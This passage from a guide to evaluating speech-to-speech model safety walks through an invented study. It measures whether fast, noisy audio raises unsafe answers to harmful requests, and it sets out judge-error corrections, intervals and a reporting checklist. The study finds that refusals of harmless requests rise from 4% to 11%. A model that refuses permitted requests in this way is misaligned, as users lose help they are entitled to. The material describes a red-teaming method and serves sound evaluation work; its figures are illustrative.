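Collecting several answers to each recording and averaging their scores also reduces random variation in the result. Some testers instead make the model always choose its most probable words, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. A model that answers a request unsafely on 20% of tries under normal settings may never do so when it always chooses its most probable words.

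### An invented study from start to finish

This example is invented. A tester wants to know whether fast speech in a noisy café makes a speech-to-speech model less safe. She prepares 100 harmful requests and a matching harmless request for each, and a synthesiser reads every request in ten voices. She then makes an altered copy of each clip at 1.5 times the speed, with chatter added 10 dB below the speech. The model answers each clip once, which gives 1,000 answers for each set of requests in each condition.

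A text judge reads Whisper's transcripts and flags 8% of the answers to harmful requests in clean audio and 14% of the answers to requests in altered audio. If the researcher stopped here, she would report that café noise and fast speech raise the attack success rate by six percentage points.

Next, three people who haven't seen the results listen to the altered requests. They can't make out ten of the harmful requests and ten of the harmless ones, so she drops those from both conditions. The text judge had flagged 32 of the 100 altered answers to the dropped harmful requests, mostly long replies about something else. On the remaining 90 requests, it flags 8% of clean answers and 12% of altered ones, which reduces the effect to four points.

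To measure the judge's errors, she runs a pilot with other requests, chosen so that enough answers are unsafe. The three listeners label 300 answers per condition by majority vote, 50 of them unsafe and 250 safe. The text judge catches 46 of the 50 unsafe answers in both conditions. It wrongly flags 8 of the 250 safe answers to clean requests (3.2%) but 17 of those to altered requests (6.8%), because the model still sometimes misunderstands and rambles. The corrected rates are

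$$\text{clean: } \frac{0.080-0.032}{0.920-0.032}=0.054 \qquad \text{altered: } \frac{0.120-0.068}{0.920-0.068}=0.061$$

so the effect is now 0.7 points. If she had labelled only answers to clean requests and used those error rates for both conditions, the altered rate would have come out at 9.9% and the effect at 4.5 points, larger than with no correction.

She also has an audio judge listen to the answers. In the pilot, it catches 40 of the 50 unsafe answers in both conditions and wrongly flags 12 safe answers to clean requests and 15 to altered ones.

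| Answers scored | Clean | Altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge, all 100 harmful requests | 8.0% | 14.0% | 6.0 points |
| Text judge, 90 intelligible requests | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| Text judge, corrected | 5.4% | 6.1% | 0.7 points |
| Audio judge, 90 intelligible requests | 9.0% | 11.0% | 2.0 points |
| Audio judge, corrected | 5.6% | 6.8% | 1.2 points |
| Harmless requests refused, 90 intelligible requests | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.0 points |

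The two judges disagree less after correction, which is mildly reassuring, though both corrections rely on the same human labels.

She then resamples the 90 requests and redraws the text judge's error rates each time. If answers to the same request are moderately alike, the 95% interval for the corrected effect runs from about −5 to +6.5 points. The study therefore doesn't show that the altered audio made the model less safe, but it can't rule out a rise of several points.

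About half of the remaining variance comes from the human-labelled sample, so labelling more answers would help. By Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, her sample should have about six or seven safe answers for every unsafe one, instead of the current five. Safe answers matter more because they far outnumber unsafe ones in the test, so a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect.

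The clearest result is that refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 11%. A transcription error could still hide a refusal or create a false one, so she has the listeners check the refusal verdicts in both conditions before she reports the increase.

### What a report must state

Readers can't repeat any of these checks if a paper gives only a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask papers to report the judge's performance on each system and attack. Fiedler asks them to state whether the rates are corrected and which kinds of randomness the interval covers. A report on an audio test needs further details, shown here with the entries from the invented study.

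| What to state | Entry in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version and date, normal randomness, turn detection off |
| Requests | 100 harmful and 100 harmless; 10 of each dropped after a listening test |
| Voices | Ten synthetic English voices, with the name of the synthesiser |
| Parameters of the alteration | 1.5x speed with pitch preserved, then café chatter at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB |
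| Number of tries | One per clip, with every answer counted separately |
| Output scored | The recorded speech, not the text returned with it |
| Recogniser | Version of Whisper, and its word error rate on answers in each condition |
| Judges | Names, versions and full prompts of the text and audio judges |
| Human labels | Three listeners who heard the audio without knowing the condition; 300 answers per condition; Krippendorff's alpha before the vote |
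| Judge errors | Text judge: 92% of unsafe answers caught in both conditions; 3.2% of safe answers flagged for clean requests and 6.8% for altered ones |
| Attack success rate | 5.4% clean and 6.1% altered, corrected; raw rates of 8% and 12% |
| Interval | −5 to +6.5 points for the difference, from resampling whole requests and redrawing the judge's error rates |
| Benign refusal rate | 4% clean and 11% altered, with the human check of the refusal verdicts |
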